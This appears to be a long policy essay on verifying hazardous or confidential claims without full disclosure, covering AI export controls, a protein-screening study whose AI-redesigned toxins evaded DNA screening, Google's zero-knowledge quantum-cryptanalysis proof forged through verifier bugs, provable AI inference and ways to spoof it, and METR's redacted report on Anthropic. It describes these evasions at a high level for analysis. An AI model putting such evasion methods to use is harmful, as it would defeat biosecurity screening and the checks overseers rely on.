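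Other parts of the government do not seem to have formally reviewed the decision either. S&P Global (2026) reports that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Courts can consider that claim, but the 2018 export control law exempts most such decisions from the usual judicial review, so a judge might never examine how dangerous the models were.

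### China's draft list and early publication

On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies to its export control list, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26. The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on the country's most sensitive data, and of AI agents that serve national defence or central government functions.

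The Chinese draft and Lutnick's letter take opposite approaches to remote access. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers running restricted models overseas, but not giving foreign customers online access to a model. Chinese companies could therefore keep selling access while the government controlled the underlying technology.

The draft also exempts technology that developers have already made public in papers or open-source releases, and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. Chinese developers therefore have a reason to publish before the list becomes final, since they might need a licence afterwards. They may already face some restrictions, though. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that some transfers have required advance registration since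 the day the draft came out.

The American exemption for published information creates a similar incentive without a deadline. If Anthropic had posted the weights of Fable 5 publicly, Commerce could not have controlled them under the ordinary reading of the EAR. That would have been bad for security, because Anthropic could switch off its own service within hours but could never recall copies that others had downloaded.

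Few companies would give away a leading model just to avoid an export licence, since keeping it secret is worth far more to them. The incentive to publish is stronger for an academic with a paper or a company that already gives its models away. They lose little by publishing early, and they might not be able to publish at all if they wait for an official's opinion.

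## Controlled access to a published paper: Microsoft's protein-screening study

Other scientists cannot check a hazardous method that is kept secret, but publishing it cannot be undone. In October 2025 the journal *Science* published a paper without its most sensitive data and software, which qualified readers can apply to access. Microsoft and a small nonprofit built the access system for this one study. The US government had no such system in 2012, when its advisers wanted to restrict the bird-flu papers.

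### What the study found

Scientists who want to study a protein usually order the DNA that encodes it from a commercial supplier. Suppliers run each order through software that looks for similarities to known toxins and pathogens. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) showed that publicly available AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that this software often missed them. The researchers then helped the software's makers repair it.

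The first trial used the poison ricin. Jake Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes screening software, tested 10,000 redesigned versions and found that the software caught almost none, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon*. The researchers then tested about 70,000 redesigned versions of 72 proteins (62 toxins and ten proteins from viruses). Before the repair, results varied widely between products, and some flagged hardly any of the versions most likely to work. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, the study's preprint (Wittmann, Alexanian et al., 2024), reports that after the repair the products caught 97% of those versions on average.

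A computer estimated which proteins were "most likely to work". The researchers made none of the proteins in a laboratory, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic. Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*, took the risk seriously but called this an important limitation, since many of the designs might be impractical to produce. A later laboratory study, which used harmless proteins as stand-ins, suggested that current design tools may not be good enough to produce proteins that both keep their function and evade detection by the repaired software. The original danger may therefore have been smaller than it appeared from the ricin trial, but the researchers did not have that evidence when they first had to decide whom to tell.

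### Two years from discovery to publication

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found the weakness in the autumn of 2023 while preparing for a workshop. A White House biosecurity official who attended told Horvitz, "You probably don't want to distribute this." The researchers followed the practice of computer security experts, who keep a weakness secret until they have a fix. *When AI Meets Biology* (Horvitz, 2025) describes ten months of confidential work with suppliers and other partners. In about July 2024 the team told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an association of more than 40 companies and organisations, about the weakness and the fix. The preprint followed in December.

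Deciding what to publish took much longer than the science. In Microsoft's podcast *More AI-resilient biosecurity with the Paraphrase Project* (2025), Wittmann recalls that software makers had a first fix within two weeks and that the team wrote and expanded the paper within a few months. The team then spent one and a half to two years deciding what it could include. Government agencies and biosecurity experts gave contradictory advice. Some thought the possible harm was too great to share anything, while others thought nobody could build defences without the details.

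The team decided to ask, for each item, how much publishing it would help someone cause harm beyond what anyone could already do with public tools. Beal saw little point in hiding the work from people who could repeat it within hours. In Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* (2025), he compared doing so to putting up a door behind someone who has already come in.

*Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for others to reproduce the work, according to The Tech. Horvitz recalls that the referees wanted some of the sensitive details that the authors had held back. Roland Dunbrack had made a similar complaint about the AlphaFold 3 paper, but *Nature* published it anyway. In response to the *Science* referees, the authors proposed controlled access, and the journal accepted. Horvitz believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered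 access for an information hazard.

The public also gained from the delay. Tessa Alexanian, a co-author, says that "a lot of information got added back in" between the preprint and the final paper. By then the team had worked out which items were risky and could publish the rest. Neither Horvitz's account nor the podcast makes clear whether the referees examined the restricted files. If they did not, they accepted the paper on the understanding that other scientists could check those files later.

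### How a scientist gets the restricted material

The steward is the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that IBBIS opened in February 2024, partly to host a shared system for screening DNA orders.

A scientist applies to IBBIS with proof of identity, an affiliation and an explanation of how they will use the material. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Alexanian, IBBIS's technical lead, says that most people with a recognisable institution and a sensible purpose should get access, and that someone without an institution can explain why. The designers concentrated on what should disqualify an applicant. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons and invites them to reply.

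The authors sorted the restricted material into tiers by how much it might help someone who meant harm. The least sensitive tier holds the redesigned protein sequences. The next adds a record of which sequences the screening software caught, and the most sensitive holds the software that produced the sequences. Before receiving the files, an approved user signs an agreement written for the material requested, which includes a promise not to disclose it.

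Horvitz writes that the arrangement allows for declassification when the risks subside, though he does not explain who would decide or by what test. If IBBIS closes, another trusted organisation is to take over. An endowment, modelled on a long-running study of AI at Stanford University, pays for storing the files and reviewing requests in perpetuity. A custodian that depended on short-term grants might run out of money while the files were still dangerous.

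### What is known about its use

IBBIS and Microsoft do not appear to have published how many people have applied, how many they approved or how long decisions took. No independent group appears to have published a replication based on the restricted files. When the paper came out, Alexanian called the system a pilot, hoped that unsuccessful applicants would explain what had gone wrong, and said IBBIS was talking to other researchers about similar arrangements. Publishing the number of requests and refusals each year, along with waiting times, would help outsiders judge the pilot without helping an attacker.

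The system has been used at least once more. In July 2026, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) gave four repaired screening products a harder test in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, and again deposited the sensitive data with IBBIS. Two products performed well without changes, and the other two did better after upgrades. The researchers warned that this kind of screening would stop working if design tools improved enough.

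That is useful evidence about the repair but not an outside check, because the 12 people who wrote the original paper also wrote the new one, with one additional author. The new paper identifies the products only by number, so a supplier choosing between them cannot tell from it which ones did well.

### Gatekeepers, money and leaks

Any committee that controls data can favour established scientists or obstruct work it dislikes. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the NIH's committees for human genetic data can take months, and that scientists have complained of arbitrary decisions that are difficult or impossible to appeal. IBBIS gives reasons, which is better than giving none. But an applicant who disagrees replies to IBBIS itself, and neither Horvitz nor Alexanian mentions a deadline or an independent appeal.

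IBBIS is also less neutral than the third party Paul Keim had in mind after the botulinum dispute. Horvitz's team at Microsoft supplied the endowment, and IBBIS's technical lead co-wrote the paper. A scientist who doubts the 97% figure must therefore request the data needed to test it from an organisation with ties to the result. An endowment gives Microsoft less influence than yearly grants would, because IBBIS does not have to please the company to keep its funding. The paper was also partly a warning about a weakness, so its authors had reason to want other people working on the problem. Even so, it would take little effort to let someone unconnected with the paper decide requests from its critics.

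The objection that files could leak is harder to answer. A signed agreement may deter a careless user, but IBBIS cannot recover a file that someone has copied. The authors reply that the design tools are public, so a leak would save an attacker some effort but not give them a new ability. This makes a leak less serious, but it also means the restrictions achieve less.

AI may further reduce the effort needed to recreate withheld material. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) worked with the biosecurity group SecureBio to test whether AI agents can rebuild biological AI tools from the partial information their developers have released. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) points out that success would undermine safeguards that depend on keeping a tool closed. A custodian would then have to review its tiers regularly, because material that took months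 to recreate when the authors sorted it might later take only an afternoon.

### From one paper to a class of data

Microsoft's authors invented their tiers after finishing the research, and the tiers apply only to their own files. In February 2026 Bloomfield and colleagues proposed sorting new data on pathogens before scientists collect it. Their concern is that AI models trained on such data could learn to design more dangerous viruses. They propose five Biosecurity Data Levels:

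| Level | What the data might teach an AI model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers most biological data | Anyone |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users under managed access, with logs |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species or escape detection | Users with accredited identities |
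| 3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease and resist treatment | Users with approval for the particular use |
| 4 | What makes potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms | Users who pass screening in advance |

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a "trusted research environment". They would send their programs to a secure computer that holds the data, and staff would check the results before releasing them. Health researchers in England already analyse patients' records this way. IBBIS, by contrast, gives approved users the files. The secure environment protects better against leaks, but it is expensive, especially for training large AI models, so Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to help pay for it.

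They also propose an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, with guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. The rules would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants. The board would have to be neutral, neither hostile to scientists nor made up of the people who fund them. The proposal would address the main weaknesses of the IBBIS arrangement, though it would need a new law and eventually similar rules in other countries.

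The proposal assumes that a model needs dangerous data to acquire dangerous abilities. Some evidence supports this. Two biological models whose developers left out certain viral data performed worse on tasks involving those viruses. When some of the researchers who wrote the proposal gave one of the models such data, its predictions improved. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) likewise found that leaving data out was effective and selective, but that further training could undo it. That strengthens the case for controlling the data itself. But the proposal covers only newly created data, and Bloomfield and colleagues concede that some models can already predict from genetic sequences alone how well viruses will thrive. If that approach keeps improving, they would have to redraw the levels.

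Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, considers it a key open question whether controls should cover only data on human pathogens or broader sets of biological data. Broader controls leave fewer gaps but obstruct ordinary research more.

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises a different concern, that the levels might have restricted much of the data scientists shared early in the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. Officials would have to recognise the outbreak quickly, though, and they know least about a new disease in its first weeks, when scientists most need the data.

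### What a frontier AI safety claim would need

Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot meaningfully help someone plan a biological attack, but keeps the test questions and answers secret. A custodian like IBBIS could show the files to approved scientists, who could judge whether the questions were hard enough and the grading fair. They could not repeat the test without the model, so the developer would also have to let them run their own questions on the exact version it described, with its safeguards on and off. Reviewers could do this in an adapted trusted research environment, bringing their tests to the model and leaving with the results.

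Commercial secrets would make this arrangement harder to apply to AI developers. Microsoft's team withheld material because it might be dangerous, and that material would be of little use to a rival technology company. An AI developer's files might reveal how it trains its models, so the custodian would have to exclude competitors' employees and set separate release conditions for hazards and trade secrets. The confidentiality agreement would have to let reviewers publish an unfavourable verdict, as long as they left out the sensitive details.

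Microsoft's two-year timetable would be too slow for a model that its developer replaces within months. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and issued a model report for Mythos 5.2 that November. A developer would therefore need to agree on the custodian, tiers and contract before it began testing. After the paper came out, Alexanian advised, "Let's do it faster next time," and IBBIS's existing forms might save some time.

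The developer would also need a reason to take part. Microsoft's authors created their system after *Science* had turned them down, and they wanted the journal's approval enough to spend money and many months getting it. A company that publishes its own model report doesn't need an editor's approval. A regulator could give it a reason by requiring outside access before release, or a large customer could refuse to buy without it. If access stays voluntary, developers can offer it mainly for the claims they expect to hold up under outside testing.

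## Proof without the method: Google's hidden quantum circuits

Microsoft's researchers let approved scientists see their restricted files. In March 2026, a team led by Google tried to convince everyone of a sensitive result without showing anyone the method. The team had found a way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects cryptocurrencies, secure websites and much else, using far fewer computing resources. They withheld the circuit designs and published zero-knowledge proofs that they had them.

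### The announcement

In elliptic-curve cryptography, each user has a private key and a public key computed from it. Ordinary computers cannot work back from the public key to the private one in any practical amount of time. A large and reliable enough quantum computer could, using an algorithm that the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994, but nobody has built one. People who have to replace the cryptography therefore want to know how large a machine the attack would need.

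The size and running time of a quantum attack depend on its circuit, the list of elementary operations that the machine would carry out. Researchers mainly count logical qubits and Toffoli gates. Logical qubits are error-corrected units of quantum memory, each made of hundreds of physical qubits, and Toffoli gates are operations that largely determine the running time. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) reports two circuits for attacking the curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other needs 1,450 and 70 million. The previous design with the fewest gates used about 200 million, and roughly twice as many qubits.

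The team estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could run either circuit, nearly 20 times fewer than earlier estimates. If the machine did half the calculation in advance, it could find a private key about nine minutes after seeing the matching public key. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a transaction, so a thief might be able to forge a payment while the real one was still waiting to be recorded.

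Google's researchers had published their earlier quantum attacks in full, but this time they feared that the details would help attackers. Ordinary software flaws usually stay secret for only a few months, but replacing a currency's cryptography could take years, and no upgrade can protect coins whose owners have lost their keys. Saying nothing was also risky, because cryptocurrency developers might delay if they thought an attack was further off than it was. An alarming figure without evidence could do damage too, since a currency's value depends on confidence. Babbush and Neven (2026) wrote in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that Google had consulted the US government.

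### How the proof works

A zero-knowledge proof involves a prover, who knows a secret, and a verifier, who does not. An honest prover must always be able to convince the verifier (completeness), a dishonest prover must have only a negligible chance of doing so (soundness), and the verifier must learn nothing except that the statement is true (zero-knowledge).

Modern zero-knowledge proofs can show that a public program produced a certain output from a secret input. The security firm Trail of Bits gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers and outputs 5. Anyone can verify that the program ran correctly without learning whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

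Google's secret input was a circuit for point addition, the most expensive step in the attack. A quantum computer would run it on many possible inputs at once, but an ordinary computer can simulate it on one input at a time. Google's public program did the following with the circuit file:

1. It computed a SHA-256 hash of the file, a short fingerprint that ties the proof to that file.
2. It used the file's contents to seed a pseudo-random number generator, which chose 9,024 test inputs.
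3. It simulated the circuit on every input and compared the results with the correct answers.
4. It counted the qubits and operations, and stopped with an error if any answer was wrong or any count exceeded the stated limit.

The program ran inside SP1, software that imitates a simple processor and records its state after every instruction. Each state must follow from the one before it, and SP1 expresses this requirement as equations. SP1 proves that the equations hold for blocks of about four million instructions, merges those proofs into one, and wraps the result in a final proof that hides the input. The certificate is only a few hundred bytes long.

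For the circuit with fewer qubits, one point addition takes at most 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, according to the certificate. The full attack needs 28 additions, each with table lookups that add about 197,000 gates. The total is about 81 million gates, within the 90 million that Google announced.

The test inputs depended on the circuit file, so Google could not simply choose inputs that its circuit handled well. A circuit that was wrong on 0.1% of inputs would pass all 9,024 tests with probability 0.999^9024, or about 1 in 8,000. A cheat could therefore make thousands of harmless changes to the file, each producing new tests, and publish whichever version passed. A circuit that was wrong on 1% of inputs would pass with probability 0.99^9024, less than 1 in 10^39, and no feasible number of attempts would help. The team therefore claimed only that its circuits were right on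 at least 99% of inputs.

Shor's algorithm tolerates some errors, so 99% accuracy is probably enough, but the proof doesn't show that. Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* points out that the proof covers one subroutine and leaves readers to work out how its errors would add up over 28 additions. If the errors were independent, all 28 additions would be right about 75% of the time, and an attacker might occasionally need a second run. The proof also doesn't cover the figure of 500,000 physical qubits, because that figure assumes engineers can keep error rates low in a far larger machine than any yet built.

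Symbolic Software, a cryptography firm, also objects that people who check the certificate can confirm only the statement Google chose. With the circuit, they could have looked for other mistakes or improved the design.

### A forged proof

In April, about two weeks after Google's announcement, Trail of Bits produced a proof of an apparently better circuit, and Google's verification software accepted it. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that the firm had found bugs in the program that tested the circuits and had made no quantum breakthrough.

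To save time, Google's program did not check that each operation in the file was one of the 18 permitted types. Trail of Bits gave its Toffoli gates an invalid type number, and the program carried them out without counting them. The program also did not check that an operation's input and output were different qubits. Using the same qubit for both let the firm erase information, which a real quantum gate cannot do. The firm's certificate listed 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, although the circuit used almost six million of these gates.

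An expert would have been suspicious of a circuit with no Toffoli gates, but the firm could have reported a believable number instead. The cryptography correctly certified that Google's program had accepted a file. The mistake was in what the program accepted as a valid circuit.

Google fixed the bugs, and Trail of Bits considered Google's scientific claims unaffected. Before the fix, though, a sceptic who had only the certificate could not rule out that Google's researchers had exploited the same bugs. Their reputation made this very unlikely, but the proof was supposed to make reputation unnecessary. Trail of Bits concluded that such proofs move trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers. The firm could find the bugs only because Google had published its testing program with good instructions. If a developer kept the testing program secret as well,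 outsiders would not know what its certificate proved.

### The circuits rediscovered

About two months after Google's announcement, André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria published circuits of similar cost, along with the code. Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, used slightly more qubits than Google and about a tenth fewer Toffoli gates:

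| Circuit for one point addition | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |

Point addition takes a lot of computation, mainly because it involves division in a number system that wraps around at a large prime. Circuits usually divide with a version of Euclid's algorithm, which needs a lot of memory for intermediate numbers. Schrottenloher split the work into two parts. The first runs Euclid's algorithm and records only which steps it took. The second replays those steps to build the answer, which saves memory and several multiplications.

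He took the main idea from a paper on a different quantum algorithm, which Google's researchers had published a few months before their announcement. Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who had found the improvement, confirmed that the key ideas were the same. Gidney wrote in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that the team had known anyone could uncover its secret by reading its earlier papers and had not expected the secret to last the year.

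The certificate did not reveal the design. But Google had published its circuits' resource requirements and, earlier, the technique behind them, so other researchers knew what figures to aim for and had a good idea of how to reach them. Ivezic (2026) argues in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* that security teams can now use the figures with confidence because they can test the circuits themselves.

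Google's paper also prompted a public contest to design better point-addition circuits. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, a co-author of the paper, helped organise the contest. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) credits several of the most important improvements to participants working with AI agents. If agents make this kind of search easier, similar secrets may not last even two months.

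### Whether to do it again

Gidney had enjoyed the experiment but advised against repeating it, for three reasons. First, announcing a secret draws attention to it, and quantum computing is such a small field that publicity could multiply the number of people working on a problem by 100. Second, knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. He gave the example of George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Third, criminals and spies can learn from the proof whom to threaten. He concluded, "We should just publish openly."

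The first two objections apply whenever a developer announces a striking result and withholds the method. A convincing proof strengthens both objections, because it removes rivals' doubt that the result is real.

The best argument for Google's approach is that it was better than publishing nothing. Others had questioned whether Gidney should publish his improvement at all, and the proof was a compromise that gave defenders a credible warning. The warning seems to have worked. Despite its objections, Symbolic Software advised every client to design new systems to withstand quantum attacks, and Schrottenloher's circuits later confirmed that Google's figures were achievable.

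The secrecy achieved little because nobody had a quantum computer that could run the circuits during those two months. Secrecy would have mattered more if attackers could have used the method immediately and defenders had needed only a few weeks to fix the problem. Trail of Bits argues that even then, the finder should eventually publish the details, normally 30 days after a fix is available, because defenders learn from them.

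### Committing to a secret with a hash

Hashing the file, the first step in Google's program, is useful by itself. Suppose a researcher finds a serious flaw in a web browser. The researcher writes a report, adds a long random string, and publishes only the hash of the whole text. After the browser's maker has fixed the flaw, the researcher releases the text, and anyone can hash it and compare the result with the published hash. Changing even one letter would give a different hash. Without the random string, an attacker could guess the text of a short report and test each guess against the hash.

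The hash proves that the researcher had written the text by a certain date. It does not prove that the flaw was real, and it reveals nothing until the researcher releases the text. A dishonest researcher could also publish hashes of 20 contradictory reports and later release only the one that turned out to be right. Readers therefore need to know how many hashes someone has published, and should be suspicious of any whose text remains unreleased.

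A zero-knowledge proof can show that a flaw exists before anyone describes it. Babbush and colleagues used one to announce a new attack. They say earlier researchers had tried this mainly on flaws that were already public.

Several organisations in earlier cases could have used hashes with little effort. MIRI could have published a hash of its forecasts for each secret project, then revealed the forecasts when the project ended. A developer that redacts a model report could publish a hash of the full text on release day, so that an investigator could later confirm that nobody had edited it. The developer would also have to specify exactly what it had hashed. Google's hashes changed between versions of its paper, although the circuits did not, because the team switched from hashing the program's internal copy of each circuit to hashing the file.

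### Proving which model gave an answer

People who use an AI model over the internet cannot see which model produces the replies. A provider might send some requests to a cheaper model, or an intruder might alter the replies. Outside evaluators similarly cannot confirm that the public is getting the model they tested.

In November 2026 Anthropic and university collaborators released FlashProve, a prototype that addresses this. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how a provider commits to a model and then proves, without revealing the weights, that the model produced each response.

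Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports performance figures for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. Committing to the model takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. One processor can then prove about 110 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and a verifier can check it in about 17 seconds. Per processor, proving takes about 72 times as long as running the model normally.

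That is too slow for every conversation but practical for many safety tests. At these rates, one processor could prove the answers to 1,000 questions of 1,024 tokens each in about 2.6 hours, and a verifier could check them in under five hours. With a public scoring program, a developer could prove its test score without releasing the model. Aligned AI could in principle have proved its CoinRun score this way while keeping its training method secret. Tests in which an agent works for hours would take far longer to prove.

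Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that FlashProve reveals the model's architecture, which OpenAI has withheld since GPT-4. FlashProve also certifies a simplified version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. Commercial services use faster arithmetic with small rounding differences, so an honest provider's real answer may not match the certified one.

Song proposes checking random samples of the computation the service performs. At the default settings, a provider could cheat on just under half of the computation in every response without failing the check. Stricter settings would need more samples and more computation. In one test on a small model, producing a proof took about 103 times as long as producing the answer, so Song suggests proving perhaps 1% of responses, chosen at random.

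A valid proof may also guarantee less than customers assume. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) describes how a provider could advertise a huge model but fill it with layers that pass their input along unchanged. Its answers would cost only as much to produce as a small model's, and its proofs would still be valid because the answers would come from the committed weights. An evaluator can avoid being misled about safety by testing the committed model itself and publishing that model's commitment, so that users can check that their proofs refer to the same model.

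The safety of a service depends on more than whether it runs the right weights. With the same weights, DeepSeek's R1 gave far more unsafe answers to jailbreaks without its filter than with it. The first version of Song's system does not cover separate filtering models, though a provider could commit to them too.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, an AI company can keep its training methods secret and still publish a result that anyone can check. Proof assistants such as Lean check every step of a formal proof against fixed rules. If the proof passes, it makes no difference whether a professor or an undisclosed AI model wrote it, so the company loses no credibility by keeping its methods secret. Publishing the proof does reveal the argument itself, the kind of detail Google wanted to hide, but nobody could rebuild the company's model from the proof.

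People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. The FlashProve team used Lean to prove that its protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge, and wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean that agreed with the fast one on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all describe the same system, so someone has to read the Lean statements and compare them with the paper and the code. Google's bugs came from a similar mismatch between the circuits its researchers meant to allow and those their program accepted.

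### What a proof could add to a safety case

A developer can certify a computation because a program can check whether its result is correct. Google's researchers knew the full set of possible inputs and could sample from it at random. They could calculate the correct answer to each test and tolerate errors on 1% of inputs.

A claim that a model is safe enough has none of these advantages. Nobody can list the prompts that people will send, and attackers look for the worst ones instead of choosing at random. No formula determines whether an answer would help someone build a weapon, so developers rely on human or AI graders, who make mistakes. Rare failures can also matter a great deal. A model that gave dangerous help on one prompt in 10,000 would pass 9,024 random tests about 41% of the time. If people sent it a billion prompts a day like the ones in the tests, it would give dangerous help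 about 100,000 times a day.

A certificate also cannot make a weak argument stronger. Even if OpenAI had proved every test score in its o3 report, the scores would not have shown that o3 was below the company's danger threshold. DeepMind would have had to define "severe harm" before it could prove that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause it.

Some parts of a safety case are still suitable for proof:

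| Part of the case | What a developer could certify | What people must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | The questions and pass mark have not changed since a given date | Whether the test is relevant and hard enough |
| Score | The committed model gave these answers, and a public program scored them | Whether the testers drew out the model's full abilities |
| Release | Users are getting answers from the same weights | Whether the filters and tools around the model are adequate |
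| Security software | The code meets a written specification | Whether the specification covers realistic attacks |
| Training | The developer followed a stated recipe (possible in principle, but not yet practical for the largest models) | Whether the recipe makes the model safe |
| Conclusion | Nothing | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

To make the judgements in the last column, people often need controlled access to what the developer withheld. The two approaches can work together. For example, reviewers could read secret test questions in confidence and decide whether they were hard enough. The public could then check that the developer had used those questions, and that the model they were now using was the one that had passed.

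## An outside evaluator with confidential access: METR's report on Anthropic

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic let METR examine its internal records for eleven weeks to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, and in early December it refused to show this material to a committee of the British Parliament.

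AI that helps build better AI could leave less time to test each model before the next one arrives. Outsiders cannot easily see this happening, because a developer can use a model internally long before releasing it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that a new model may already be helping to build its successor while the public knows only the previous generation.

### Eleven weeks of access

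METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about 15 interviews and studied data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and employees' use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic also gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model.

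This was more than METR had expected, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received the chance to run the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's measurements of them.

Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, and it was unsure how far the gains carried over to more open-ended work.

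The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

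METR got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. It said this might be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Employees gave METR different explanations. One researcher said that some experiments used to go untried because they took too long to code, and that people now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

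In informal polls on Slack, employees said on average that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour may still have to wait days for the results, and the idea may not work.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material, in line with terms METR had published in October. METR could freely state its broadest conclusions about risk, but it reports that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

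METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (better methods, as opposed to more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. This is roughly what California's SB 53 requires of developers that redact their own safety documents. Readers learn what kind of evidence is missing, but not which conclusion it favours. Brinsa quotes METR as saying that the public must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

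By contrast, Sato said that the redactions in METR's earlier report on GPT-5 did not affect its conclusions or tone.

Anthropic's reasons for the redactions are partly commercial and partly about safety, since rivals could use the details to catch up. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the industry to slow down, and on that view, helping rivals go faster would be dangerous. Both reasons justify withholding the details from other AI companies, but they are much weaker reasons for withholding them from people who do not build AI and can keep a secret.

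### Checking "about twice as fast"

A reader can check part of METR's main conclusion. Anthropic's released models are available to test, Epoch AI publishes its own version of the index, and METR's range of estimates shows how much the result depends on its assumptions.

The released models' scores alone could also mean that Anthropic made one large jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise improved at its old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was always sceptical of this explanation but considered it valid until METR added scores for the internal models. Including the newest of these raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made a lasting change more plausible than a single jump.

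Readers can see that the newer scores support METR's conclusion, but they cannot test the models that received them. They have to trust that Anthropic measured its models fairly and that METR would have noticed if it had not.

Readers also have to trust METR's reading of the evidence they cannot see. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that its full case is stronger than the one it was allowed to publish. That may be so, but METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to put it together. The hidden evidence therefore might not settle the matter.

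Mowshowitz also lists among the central findings that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. This is harder to check than the benchmark trend because readers need to know which bottlenecks METR considered and why it dismissed them, and Anthropic removed that analysis.

Outsiders can still dispute how METR explained the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which software progress depends on research labour and on the computing power available for experiments:

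progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

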